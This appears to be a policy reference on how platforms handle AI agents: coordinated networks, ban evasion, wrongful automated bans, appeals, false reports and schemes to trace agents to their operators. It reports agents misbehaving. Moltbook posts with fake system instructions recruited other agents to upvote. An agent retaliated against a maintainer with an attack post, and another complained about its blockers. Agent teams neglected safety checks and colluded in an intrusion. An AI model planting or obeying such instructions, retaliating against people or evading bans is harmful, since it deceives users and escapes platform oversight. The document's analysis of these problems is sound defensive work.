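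With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the teams' software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agents' software. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a different task, so a model that does well on one task may not do well on another.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as another agent's job. Reviewing each other's work and using a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to fix any part of the system.

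No agent in these teams was trying to deceive anyone, so a rule that depends on deceptive intent would not apply. The teams worked on private tasks, so the experiments can't show how often similar failures happen on online platforms. But an operator can't assume that a group of agents is safe just because each one behaved well when tested alone. Srinivasan and colleagues also give some support to requiring a named person to answer for a whole group of agents, although the safety lead in their experiments was itself an agent.

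Agents have also cooperated without authorisation in a real incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found agents working together in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### Do existing rules cover coordination?

Rules generally define coordinated inauthentic behaviour by common control, deceptive intent or both. Whether they apply to agents depends on how the agents came to act together.

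| | One operator runs several agents | Different operators' agents converge | One agent recruits others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example on the coffee forum | The retailer's 12 accounts praise one grinder | Agents run by 12 hobbyists read the same review and recommend the same grinder | The retailer's agent asks other people's agents to upvote its posts |
| Common control? | Yes | No | No, the other agents have their own operators |
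| Deceptive intent? | Usually, on the operator's part | Not necessarily | Depends on the request |
| Evidence | Probable cases on Moltbook | Mixed | Requests on Moltbook, but no count of agents that complied |

Meta's rule would cover the retailer's 12 accounts if they posed as independent customers, because the retailer would control them all and be using them to deceive. If the retailer labelled all 12 and named the shop, there would be little deception, but the forum could still apply its spam rules or limit the retailer to one account.

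The rule doesn't cover the hobbyists' agents, and it probably shouldn't. The forum wouldn't punish 12 people for recommending a grinder after reading the same review. Agents can do more damage to a ranking because they can vote on every new post, but the forum can solve this without accusing any operator of wrongdoing, by capping the agents' actions or giving their votes less weight.

The wording of existing rules matters most for recruitment. One of the campaigns that 10a Labs found on Moltbook consisted of 1,884 posts with fake system instructions for agents to upvote or follow accounts. These posts are deceptive, but a rule against misleading people might not apply because the immediate target is software. An open request such as "please upvote this" involves no deception. Platforms could prohibit accounts from soliciting votes or giving instructions to other people's agents, whether or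 not the request is honest. The recruiter's operator should be held responsible for the request. The operators of the recruited agents should get a notice first, because someone may have manipulated their agents.

### Coordination and the four questions

When one operator runs the network, existing rules usually cover the conduct, but reviewers need different evidence. They have to compare logins, registration data and timing across accounts, and allow for similarities that come from common software. The operator must answer for all the accounts together. The usual sanction is also inadequate, since suspending one of the retailer's 12 accounts leaves the other 11. Under the test, this case calls for an "agent suspected" marker on the existing category for spam or fake accounts.

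Convergence could meet the literal test for a separate category, because the rules miss it and reviewers need different evidence, but a category is useful only if people can recognise what they are supposed to report. A forum member may notice several new accounts praising the same grinder but can't see who voted, where the accounts logged in, or what they did in hundreds of other threads. Someone who came across Li's four accounts would have seen differently worded comments, often less than a minute apart, on a site where more than half of first comments arrive within a minute anyway.

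A separate category for coordinated agents would therefore attract guesses and give users a new way to accuse people who merely agree. Platforms have to find most networks themselves. User reports can still provide leads, so the form should let a reporter list several accounts and link to the threads where they appeared together. If the forum traces all 12 accounts to the retailer, it can act against them at once. If it finds 12 unconnected hobbyists, it should close the report without a penalty and consider a limit on how often agents may post or vote.

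## Enforcement records on ban evasion and mistaken bans

If the coffee forum bans all 12 of the retailer's accounts, the retailer can register a thirteenth. The forum then has to recognise the new account as the retailer's without also banning a hobbyist who likes the same grinder. Platforms report removing large numbers of accounts, but publish hardly anything on how many belonged to someone they had banned before. More is known about wrongful bans, mostly because the people who lost their accounts went to journalists.

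### How platforms link a new account to a banned one

Platforms can look for signs of coordinated networks in their own records and in what the accounts post, but volunteer moderators can usually see only the posts. On Reddit, these moderators made more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), so people who can't see who registered an account do much of the enforcement.

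Research on ban evasion predates today's AI agents. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, found no existing dataset, so they built one from Wikipedia's records of "sockpuppet groups", sets of accounts that Wikipedia had attributed to one person. Wikipedia had banned 19,395 such groups by March 2021, and the researchers kept 18,707. They sorted the accounts in each group by creation date and matched each banned account with at most one successor. They included only successors that Wikipedia had also banned for malicious behaviour. The dataset therefore leaves out people who behaved well after returning or were never recognised, and a detector trained on it will mostly find people who resemble those already caught.

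*Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) distinguishes ban evasion, in which someone creates a second account only after being banned, from sockpuppetry, in which one person runs several accounts at once. When Reddit hid 21 of the University of Zurich's 34 accounts on r/changemyview, the other 13 carried on. A rule against creating a new account after a ban would not apply to those 13, so the rule should also cover operators who continue through an account they already have.

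Some signals that link two human accounts mean less when software runs both.

| Signal | Two accounts run by people | Two accounts run by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and payment details | Probably the same person or household | Probably the same operator, whatever the model |
| Logins and devices | Probably the same person or household | Perhaps only the same hosting company |
| Subjects and goals | Similar interests | Still useful, because the operator usually wants the same thing |
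| Knowledge of the earlier dispute | The same person or an ally | Perhaps the same stored memory or instructions |
| Writing style | Personal habits | Mostly the same model |
| Hours of activity | Similar daily routines | Perhaps only the same default schedule |

Writing style loses the most value as evidence when applied to agents, because it may mostly identify the model, which many unrelated operators share. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) attributes a model's style to its training and notes that it may persist across very different prompts. The paper cites work by Bisztray and colleagues, who could tell which of five models had written a piece of code with 95.4% accuracy. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a test in which language models judged whether two pieces of code had the same author. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.78 with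 the right answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A forum that treated matching style as proof of ban evasion would ban unrelated operators for using the same model as the retailer.

The best signals of ban evasion lead to the operator. After a ban, the retailer will still want to sell the same brand, and its new account will still need a contact address. Neither signal is conclusive by itself, since other shops sell the brand too.

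Linking accounts can also spread a mistake from one person to another. In Hoodline's *Maryland Users Say Meta AI Wrongly Disabled Instagram Accounts* (2026), a mother says Meta's systems flagged her teenage daughter's Instagram account for child exploitation. By morning Meta had permanently disabled the family's linked Instagram and Facebook accounts, and she could find no appeal button. When one account is flagged, a link is a good reason to review the other account rather than ban it automatically.

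### Who counts as the same offender

An agent's operator, model, configuration (its instructions and memory) and account can each change separately. The table shows the consequences if a platform treats the operator as the offender.

| What changes after the ban | What stays the same | Ban evasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Operator, model, configuration | Yes |
| Account and model | Operator, configuration | Yes |
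| Account, model and configuration | Operator | Yes, unless the platform agreed to accept a corrected agent |
| Account and operator | Model, configuration | No, unless the new operator is acting for the old one |

The other definitions work badly. A ban on the model would affect every other customer of the model's provider. A ban on the configuration would lapse whenever someone edited a file, which some agents can do themselves. The operator is the only one of the four who can understand a ban and decide to obey it. Defining the banned party as the operator also fits GitHub's limit on free accounts per person and Wikipedia's practice of treating a bot and its operator as one.

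The last row will annoy moderators, because the project might face the same quarrel again if a stranger started a new agent with a copy of the matplotlib agent's personality file. But the stranger would never have been banned, and the platform could act as soon as the new agent misbehaved.

A ban can likewise apply to an account, an agent or an operator. Banning an account is quick and doesn't require anyone to establish who runs it, but it is only a small setback for a determined operator. In The Star, a marketer who helps clients get cited by AI systems calls the risk of suspension on Reddit "just something that we have to work around". Banning an agent makes sense when the operator meant well and the software was faulty, because the operator can come back with a better one. This works only if the operator cooperates, since the platform can't see what has changed. Banning an operator covers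 every account and agent they run, but it needs the strongest evidence, and someone banned by mistake could lose their personal account as well.

A useful compromise would be to ban the operator from running agents and leave their personal account open. Platforms don't always have such intermediate sanctions. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised the company for having no penalty for serious violations between its ordinary strikes and a permanent ban. The Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* suggests a long but temporary suspension where there are mitigating factors.

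The notice has to state the scope of the ban and reach the operator. A retailer who learns only that one login has stopped working may honestly think a new account is allowed. An agent that can register accounts might open one before its operator knows about the ban. The operator should still be responsible for the new account, but a warning would be a fairer first step than a heavier sanction.

There is little evidence of how often ban evasion or mistaken bans happen. Neither TomWikiAssist nor HermeneuticMind is known to have returned to Wikipedia under another name.

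### Reddit's human checks

Reddit has tried to distinguish people from software before deciding on a sanction. On 25 March 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced in a post that registered automated accounts would carry an "[App]" label and that some suspicious accounts would have to confirm that a person was behind them. He also promised easier ways to report suspected bots (PPC Land, 2026).

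The check is for accounts that are neither permitted bots nor obvious spammers. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Huffman said it would apply in "rare" cases, when Reddit detects signs of automated posting or other bot-like behaviour. PPC Land adds that these accounts may include web agents, which use the site without registering as applications. Reddit may restrict an account that doesn't pass. Huffman ruled out requiring the check for everyone.

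Reddit began with methods on the user's own device, such as Face ID and passkeys, which replace a password with a physical action like touching a sensor. It was also considering World ID, a service that scans a person's face or eyes to verify that they are a unique human without giving Reddit their name. Huffman called government ID the least preferred option, for use only where the law requires it, as in the UK and Australia.

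A passkey is decent evidence that a person was present when the account took the check. As PPC Land notes, it doesn't show whether one person or several are behind a set of accounts. It also doesn't show who normally writes the posts. It is even less useful against ban evasion, because the banned operator is also a person and can pass the check. A credential limited to one per person could help with that, but Reddit had only begun to consider it.

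The check fits Reddit's aim, which Huffman described as making sure that a human account was behind the content. He declined to set a site-wide rule on AI-written text, so someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer should pass. Accounts that mix human and automated activity remain a problem. A moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a script for routine tasks might receive the "[App]" label, and Huffman acknowledged this when users raised it.

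Reddit doesn't seem to have published any results of the checks. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* summarises figures that Reddit released in July 2026 on its automated enforcement. Reddit was blocking 23 million views of spam a day, catching about 25,000 posts and comments, and revoking nearly two million inauthentic votes. Its systems now look for suspicious activity from the moment someone creates an account. Neither Engadget's article nor the one in Social Media Today gives the number of accounts that Reddit asked to verify, or how many passed.

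The two outlets also give different periods for a 20% fall in users' exposure to spam. Engadget compares January to March 2026 with the previous three months, while Social Media Today describes a fall over a year. If Engadget is right, the period ended less than a week after Huffman announced the checks, so the checks can have contributed almost nothing to the fall.

The number of revoked votes may be the most informative figure for handling agents. Reddit revoked almost 80 votes for every post or comment it caught. Other users can't see who cast a vote, so they could not have reported most of this activity, whatever categories the report menu offered. Revoking a vote also does little harm if Reddit is wrong, which makes it a better automatic measure than a ban.

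### What the totals leave out

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to PPC Land, or about 36 million a year. The figure counts accounts rather than operators, so one operator who loses a hundred accounts adds as much to it as a hundred operators who lose one each. Reddit doesn't say how many of the accounts used AI or how many belonged to someone it had already banned.

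Other companies' summaries also lack separate figures for agents. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions 10.9 million accounts that Meta took down in 2025 because of links to scam centres, and Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026), from the company behind WordPress.com, discusses AI-generated complaints, but neither counts agents. *Transparency Hub*, from the model provider Anthropic, records 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, but these are accounts with Anthropic itself, and the total doesn't distinguish people who chatted with Claude from those who used it to run an agent elsewhere.

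Nobody can therefore calculate from these figures how often agents evade bans, or whether they do so more often than people do. A platform that wanted to find out could publish how many accounts it sanctioned as agents, how many of these it traced to an operator it had already banned, and how many of those sanctions it reversed on appeal.

### Why a good detector can mostly flag people

The missing figures matter because the share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common agents are. Suppose a platform has a million accounts and uses software that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. The table shows the results if 2% of accounts are agents and if 0.2% are.

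| | 2% agents | 0.2% agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the platform | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents flagged | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| People flagged | 9,800 | 9,980 |
| All flagged accounts | 27,800 | 11,780 |
| People as a share of those flagged | 35% | 85% |

The software is equally accurate in both cases and wrongly flags almost the same number of people, but in the second case there are far fewer agents to catch, so a larger share of the bans would be mistakes. A platform can learn little about that share from an advertised 1% error rate unless it also knows roughly how many agents it has.

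A second test can greatly reduce the share of people among the accounts a platform acts on. If 0.2% of accounts are agents and the platform acts only when two equally accurate tests both flag an account, it acts on 1,620 agents and about 100 people. That lowers the share of people from 85% to about 6%. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because someone who schedules posts through the night may look automated to both.

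The harm from a mistake also depends on what the platform does after flagging an account. Banning every flagged account would shut out nearly 10,000 people, while asking the account holders to touch a sensor would take most of those people a minute. This is a good argument for Reddit's approach, although some people will have no suitable device or will refuse. One Reddit user told Huffman that she had lost an Instagram account after a system misidentified her as a bot, and that sending videos of herself had not restored it.

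### Meta's wrongful bans

The most prominent recent examples of heavier consequences come from Meta. In March 2026 it announced that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. Wallace (2026), citing the Financial Times in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that by June language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of the work in some categories by the end of the year.

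*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes several cases that the New York Times investigated. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers until Meta flagged their accounts for fraud. Meta rejected their appeal after a week and told them they couldn't request another. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, had her accounts seized by hackers and then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

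Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. It also pointed out that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair point about the new tools, but it doesn't address the complaint about appeals. The 13% is relative to the human error rate, which Meta hasn't disclosed for account bans. If human reviewers wrongly decided 100 cases in 1,000, the new tools would wrongly decide 87.

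Meta's other published error rate is no more helpful. In its integrity reports, Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted in one quarter of 2025, but it doesn't give mistakes as a share of removals. Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts, so even 0.05% of 200 billion would be 100 million mistakes. The rate also covers content rather than accounts, and a person who loses an account loses every post at once. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

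In May 2026, Meta's removal of fake and inactive accounts also affected legitimate users in Taiwan, including celebrities, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta's AI-Driven Account Purge Causes Mass Suspensions and Follower Losses* (2026).

In the case most relevant to agents, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, a protest movement, on 17 October during a national day of action. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that a tool using Anthropic's Claude had read profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate. An automated review restored the account after about an hour and a half, but the organisers couldn't get back in until the early evening. Meta apologised but didn't say who had operated the tool or why.

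According to Meta, the detector correctly identified automated activity, but the suspension was still a mistake. The coalition was a real organisation, and its tool had apparently only read content. A platform that treats "automated" as "fake" will keep making this error as more people let assistants browse for them. Slowing the requests would have controlled the traffic while letting the organisers keep their account.

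### Appeals without evidence

Some appeals are closed too quickly for anyone to have considered them. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) recounts how Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman, lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026. She appealed and learned within minutes that her case was closed. Meta never told her which rule she had broken, and only chatbots answered her.

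Under the Digital Services Act, people in the EU can take a disputed suspension to an independent dispute body. The largest published record of these disputes is Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026. Users sent the centre more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and over 5,000 were within its remit. It received the content it needed for a review in fewer than 150 cases. The centre overturned the suspension in 35% of these, but platforms had in effect selected the sample by deciding which cases to document, so the true share of wrongful suspensions could be higher or lower. The Public's *Facebook leaves no room for appeal* reports that Meta supplied evidence in fewer than 100 of 4,600 cases.

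When a platform sends nothing, the centre may rule in the user's favour by default. Platforms don't have to comply with the ruling, so a user who wins may remain banned.

Agent cases would fit this procedure badly even if platforms cooperated. The centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but an account banned for undeclared automation or ban evasion may never have published one. The evidence is in its logins and history. Most of the suspensions within the centre's remit were already for breaches of "account policies", which may explain some of the missing material. A platform could instead send a short summary with the date of the earlier ban, the kinds of records that matched and how reliable the match is, so that a reviewer could test the decision without seeing another user's private data.

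In its first case on a permanently disabled account, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's ban because the account had threatened a journalist. The Board also said that users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, learn whether automation played a part in the decision, and have a person review borderline cases. These principles suit accounts suspected of being agents well. Meta can evidently provide fast human review when required. Wallace reports that Meta promised Brazil's electoral court a human check within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Two campaigns are much easier to serve than billions of users, but a platform could reserve fast human review for accounts with many years of history.

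Appeals are also a poor way to count mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, equal to about 3.5% of its bans in that period, and reversed 42,000 decisions. That is about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The true share of mistakes could be well above 0.4%, because most banned users never appealed, and some of those with a good case may have given up or opened another account.

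### False and bulk reports

Reports can cause wrongful bans too, and software makes them easy to file. In the second half of 2025, Automattic received 838 unusable copyright notices from one company, Enforcity. The notices were AI-generated and concerned material that didn't exist on Automattic's services. If each took ten minutes to check, all 838 would take about 140 hours. Enforcity kept sending notices after Automattic had repeatedly explained the problem. Automattic suspects that such companies earn money for each notice, valid or not.

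There is no sign that Enforcity meant to hurt anyone in particular, but an agent with a grievance could use the same method against one moderator or rival. TomWikiAssist posted a single complaint on a public page about the editors who had blocked it, which wasted a modest amount of time. Two hundred private reports against one editor, each worded differently, would be much harder to recognise as one dispute.

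People can also abuse accusations that an account is an agent. Reddit plans to use reports of suspected bots, including informal comments by other users, as one signal. PPC Land notes the risk that people will use them to force checks on accounts with unpopular opinions, and Huffman's post contained no specific safeguards. A platform can reduce the risk by requiring evidence from the account's own records before it asks for a check. Accusations from people who have all read the same angry thread shouldn't count as independent evidence.

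The EU already has a rule against repeatedly filing unfounded reports, and US copyright law makes anyone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement liable for damages. Knowledge is hard to establish when software invents the infringement and nobody checks it, but an operator who continues after several corrections can hardly claim ignorance.

### The report options for evasion and false reports

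Ban evasion needs an "agent suspected" marker on the existing category rather than a separate category for agents. Platforms generally prohibit people from returning after a ban, and they can close the gap in the wording by stating that a ban on an agent covers its operator's other agents and accounts unless the notice says otherwise. The answer to each of the remaining three questions in the test is yes, because reviewers need evidence about the operator rather than the writing style, the operator has to answer for the return, and banning one more account achieves little.

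The form should ask for the name of the earlier account and why the reporter thinks the same operator is back. On the coffee forum, a member might write that a new account recommends the same grinder and has mentioned the old argument. Staff would then compare the registration records. If the records link the new account to the retailer, and the retailer had received the earlier notice, the forum can ban the retailer from running any agents. If they don't, the new account stays unless it has itself broken a rule.

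Users don't need a new option for reporting misuse of the reporting system, because the target of false reports rarely learns who sent them and so has nobody to select in a menu. The rules already cover most of this misuse, and the evidence for both people and agents is how many reports someone files and how many are baseless. Read literally, the test would still call for a marker, since the operator has to answer for an agent's reports and suspending one account's right to report may not stop the operator's other accounts. The platform's staff should add the marker themselves when the filing pattern suggests an agent, and then limit reports from all of the operator's accounts together. They should still read any report of a threat or other immediate danger, because even an operator with a long record of baseless complaints may occasionally be right.

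## Proposals for tracing an agent to the person responsible

The coffee forum can ban the retailer from running agents only if it can find the retailer. GitHub requires the owner of a machine account to give a valid email address, but a forum may have only an invented name and a free email address. Researchers, internet engineers and Chinese state bodies have designed ways to link an agent to someone responsible before anything goes wrong. The table compares three of them.

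| | Agent IDs | Signed web requests | Credentials with a hidden name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the credential? | Probably the company that supplies the agent | Nobody; the agent's side publishes its own keys | A state agency, after another agency has verified the person |
| What does the platform see? | An ID for one running agent, with information attached | A web address, and proof that the sender holds a key published there | An agent's ID, and proof that it belongs to a verified person |
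| Who can unmask the operator? | The issuing company, if it knows its customer | Nobody, using the signature alone | A legal authority that compels both agencies |
| What can happen after abuse? | The platform asks the company to stop the agent | The platform blocks the address | The platform blocks the agent, or the state cuts off the person's credentials |

### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, much as each aircraft has its own registration. Anyone dealing with the system could look up information attached to the ID, including whom to contact to shut the system down.

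If the coffee retailer rented its agent from a software company, the company could attach an ID to each of the agent's replies. A moderator would look up the ID and ask the company to stop that agent, without blocking the company's other customers. The company would know that the retailer was renting the agent, even if the forum didn't.

The framework is not a finished protocol, so much depends on how companies implement it. An ID for one instance also does little to prevent ban evasion, because the retailer can start another instance. The forum would need a second identifier that stays the same for all of the retailer's agents.

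### Signed web requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth. Its September 2026 draft by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describes how an agent can prove which web address it belongs to:

1. The operator, or the company that supplies the agent, creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public one at a web address.
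2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address and an expiry time, preferably within 24 hours.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can apply its rules to the address, for example by limiting how often the agent may post.

Signing prevents a stranger from pretending to be a known agent, but a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent or whether it is honest. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an operator can abandon one address and set up another, and say the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

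A signature may also be weak evidence of what an agent posted, because the minimum version covers the website's name and the address of the keys but not the text. Someone who intercepts the request could attach different text and reuse the signature until the signature expires. An agent can prevent this by also signing a digest, a short code calculated from the text, but the draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A forum that wants to use signatures in disputes should ask for the digest.

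A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a "card" on which whoever runs an agent states its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. The card could give moderators a contact, but its reliability would depend on the person who filled it in.

### A verified person whose name stays hidden

China's planned system starts with the person instead of the agent. Registration is voluntary, but services can require the credential. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who work for organisations that built or help to run the system, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They wrote the paper before the public launch, which was due in the third quarter of 2026, so it has no figures on how well the system works.

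A person first proves their identity to an online service of the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check. The ministry sends a reference number, but not the person's name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body. The person then installs the center's software alongside the agent and registers the agent's public key, and the center issues a credential. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service keeps the proof, which shows that a verified person is behind the agent without identifying them.

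To learn the name, a legal authority must first compel the center to hand over the reference number and then compel the ministry to match it to a person. Neither agency can identify the person alone, but both belong to the same state, and He and colleagues concede that no technical barrier prevents a government from identifying someone by compelling both. Each agency may keep a log of its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace. The system also doesn't notify the person being traced.

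Hiding the name makes it harder for a platform to enforce a ban. If the coffee forum blocks one agent, the retailer can register another, and the forum can't tell that the same person has returned. The center is technically able to cut off a person's agents, but it may do so only on a formal request from an authorised government agency. He and colleagues do not specify which agencies qualify, whether existing credentials would stop working, or how someone could appeal.

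A better design for platforms might use numbers like the ministry's reference numbers, which stay the same for one person at one organisation but differ between organisations. If the forum received its own number for each operator, it could recognise the retailer behind a thirteenth account without learning the retailer's name, and other forums couldn't use the number to track the retailer. In the Chinese system, only the two agencies hold these numbers.

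Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. Someone could pay a stranger to pass the face check once and then attach any number of agents to the stranger's identity. He et al. expect a black market in such identities, as has happened with other real-name systems.

They argue that monitoring, reputation and technical restrictions can all help, but that a victim can get a legal remedy only against a specific person. That is right for a lawsuit, but platforms usually need only an address that reaches the operator and a way to recognise the operator later. Shambaugh would have needed a name to sue over the attack on him, but only a working contact to ask someone to switch the agent off.

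### What platforms would owe agents in return

Operators have little reason to identify their agents if platforms use the information to block them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes requiring agents to identify themselves and their principals (the people who authorised them), and requiring platforms to disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why.

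Pattison and colleagues argue that people who may use a service should normally be free to send an agent to use it for them. A platform can't respect that freedom if it can't distinguish a customer's agent from a data scraper with the same login. Customers can't choose sensibly between platforms if some secretly slow or block their agents. Pattison and colleagues add that any restriction should address a concrete risk in the least restrictive way. They accept server costs, fraud and other people's privacy as reasons to restrict agents, but not the protection of a platform's market position.

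This works well for an agent that books a table through its user's account, but less well on a forum, where other members read the agent's posts and may spend time answering them. A person's right to join a conversation doesn't obviously include a right to send software instead. Pattison and colleagues consider Wikipedia's block of TomWikiAssist compatible with their principles and allow for human-only spaces such as support groups. But they want platforms to treat these spaces as exceptions and justify each one concretely. That seems too demanding for a forum like r/changemyview, which exists so that people can talk to each other.

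US law doesn't generally impose either duty. Pattison and colleagues think legislators are most likely to agree on disclosure, and say their ideas are close to a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026. The EU already requires many agents to disclose that they are AI, and requires platforms to explain many of their sanctions, but these duties don't require platforms to publish a policy on which agents they admit.

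### Privacy, cost and control

Some operators have good reasons to stay anonymous. For example, someone whose agent asks about an embarrassing illness on a forum would reveal the illness by attaching their name. Pattison and colleagues suggest that where a person could have visited anonymously, the agent should by default show only that someone has authorised it. Withholding the name may not keep the person anonymous, because, as He and colleagues point out, services could pool their records of one agent, and an agent that books appointments for a single household identifies that household whatever its credential hides.

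These proposals may exclude small operators. Signing requests is fairly easy, since it takes only a pair of keys and a web page to publish the public key. But if large platforms accept only signers on an approved list, a student whose agent corrects spelling in software manuals is unlikely to be on it. A national credential could also exclude people, because open-source projects and hobby forums routinely have contributors from dozens of countries, and He and colleagues say that theirs would not automatically be valid abroad.

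Identification also gives platforms more power over competitors. Amazon wanted Perplexity's assistant to identify itself in a way that would have made it easy to block. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to compare three ways of deciding who controls such access. If platforms can block any agent, users and developers invest too little in useful ones. If users can send any agent, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to others. Zhang and Xu favour a third option, in which agents that meet set standards for authorisation, security and record-keeping have protected access, and platforms may refuse the rest.

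The simulations are illustrative, so they support the reasoning more than any estimate of the benefit. Certification would also give considerable power to whoever sets the standards, and audits could cost the student more than the agent is worth. To reduce that burden, a forum could ask most operators only for a label and a confirmed contact address, and reserve stricter checks for agents that post in bulk or have broken a rule.

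None of these designs can make a dishonest operator enrol. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone can download an open-weight model and use or modify it without the developer's oversight. An operator could run one on a home computer and register the account under an invented name. Meunier and Major note that an unsigned request gives a website no information about the sender and could equally come from a person.

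Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 accounts are agents and 40 of them enrol. The other 10 are among the 960 accounts without a credential, so treating a missing credential as suspicious would mean questioning 950 people to find 10 agents. Enrolment still gives the forum a contact for 40 of the 50 agents, but it can't replace investigation of the rest.

### Reporting an agent to its model provider

When nobody can reach the operator, a victim or a moderator can try the model provider. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, makes users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through browsers and other tools. Its rules cover all four kinds of conduct:

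- Consumer-facing agents that communicate directly with outsiders must disclose that they are AI, and bots may not claim to be human.
- Users may not harass people or compile information about them in order to harass them.
- Users may not get around the terms of other platforms, which would include a ban from a forum.
- Users may not run networks of fake accounts or build tools for them.

The last rule is part of a new section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The company had already banned this, but the rules were scattered. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a separate list of examples, also prohibits using agents to file bulk abuse reports against people.

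The new policy is looser on automated publishing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the previous version treated automatically generated content for outside readers as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure of AI, and that the new version drops it from the high-risk list. An agent's blog may well have fallen under the old rule, and a human reviewer could have stopped an attack like the one on Shambaugh before it was published. The operator is still responsible if a post harasses someone, but this doesn't prevent the post from going online.

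Rijo also notes that Anthropic can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the old policy referred to Anthropic learning of one. This change helps outsiders, who can rarely prove who runs an agent. It also increases the risk that a false complaint interrupts someone's legitimate work, although the new policy adds warnings and limits as milder responses.

An outsider can write to the email address that Anthropic gives for reporting harmful output. Someone who encountered the agent on a forum can't use the feedback buttons in Anthropic's products. A useful complaint would include links, the exact wording of the posts and the times they appeared, since Anthropic has to work out which customer was responsible. The policy sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't commit the company to passing the complaint on to the operator. The person complaining may not know that Anthropic is the right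 company to contact, because an agent that discloses it is AI doesn't have to say that it runs on Claude.

This route is weakest against an operator who uses several providers, as the matplotlib agent's operator did. One provider may see only the research into a person while another sees only the request for a blog post, and neither task looks like retaliation by itself. If one provider closes the operator's account, the agent can switch to another provider and keep its forum login.

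Threats or a large network are still worth reporting to the provider, which may be able to stop an agent on many sites at once. The forum is better placed to act on a single undeclared account that recommends grinders.

### The coffee report from form to appeal

The forum can handle the report about the coffee account without any of the new identity systems, as long as the contact address works. The table separates what some platforms or laws already provide from what would be new. The order of the steps and the time limits below are this reference's own proposal.

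| Step | Exists today | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Menus, links and text boxes | An option or marker for suspected agents |
| Evidence | Activity, registration and login records | Signatures and public keys saved with the report |
| Notice | Instagram's notices about missing labels | A notice to the operator before any penalty |
| Deadline | Vitest's three days for a person to respond | A fixed period for operators to reply |
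| Pause | Reddit's restrictions on accounts that fail a human check | A stop on new activity that leaves old posts visible |
| Sanction | Suspension of the account | A ban on running agents that spares the operator's personal account |
| Appeal | Complaint procedures on larger platforms in the EU | A named person who confirms the facts |

The member chooses "This account seems to run without a person and doesn't say so". The form has fields for links to three replies, the signs the member noticed, and the account's answer if anyone has asked whether it is an AI. The member mentions the replies at all hours and the constant praise for one grinder. The forum doesn't give the account holder the member's name, because an agent might retaliate against the member.

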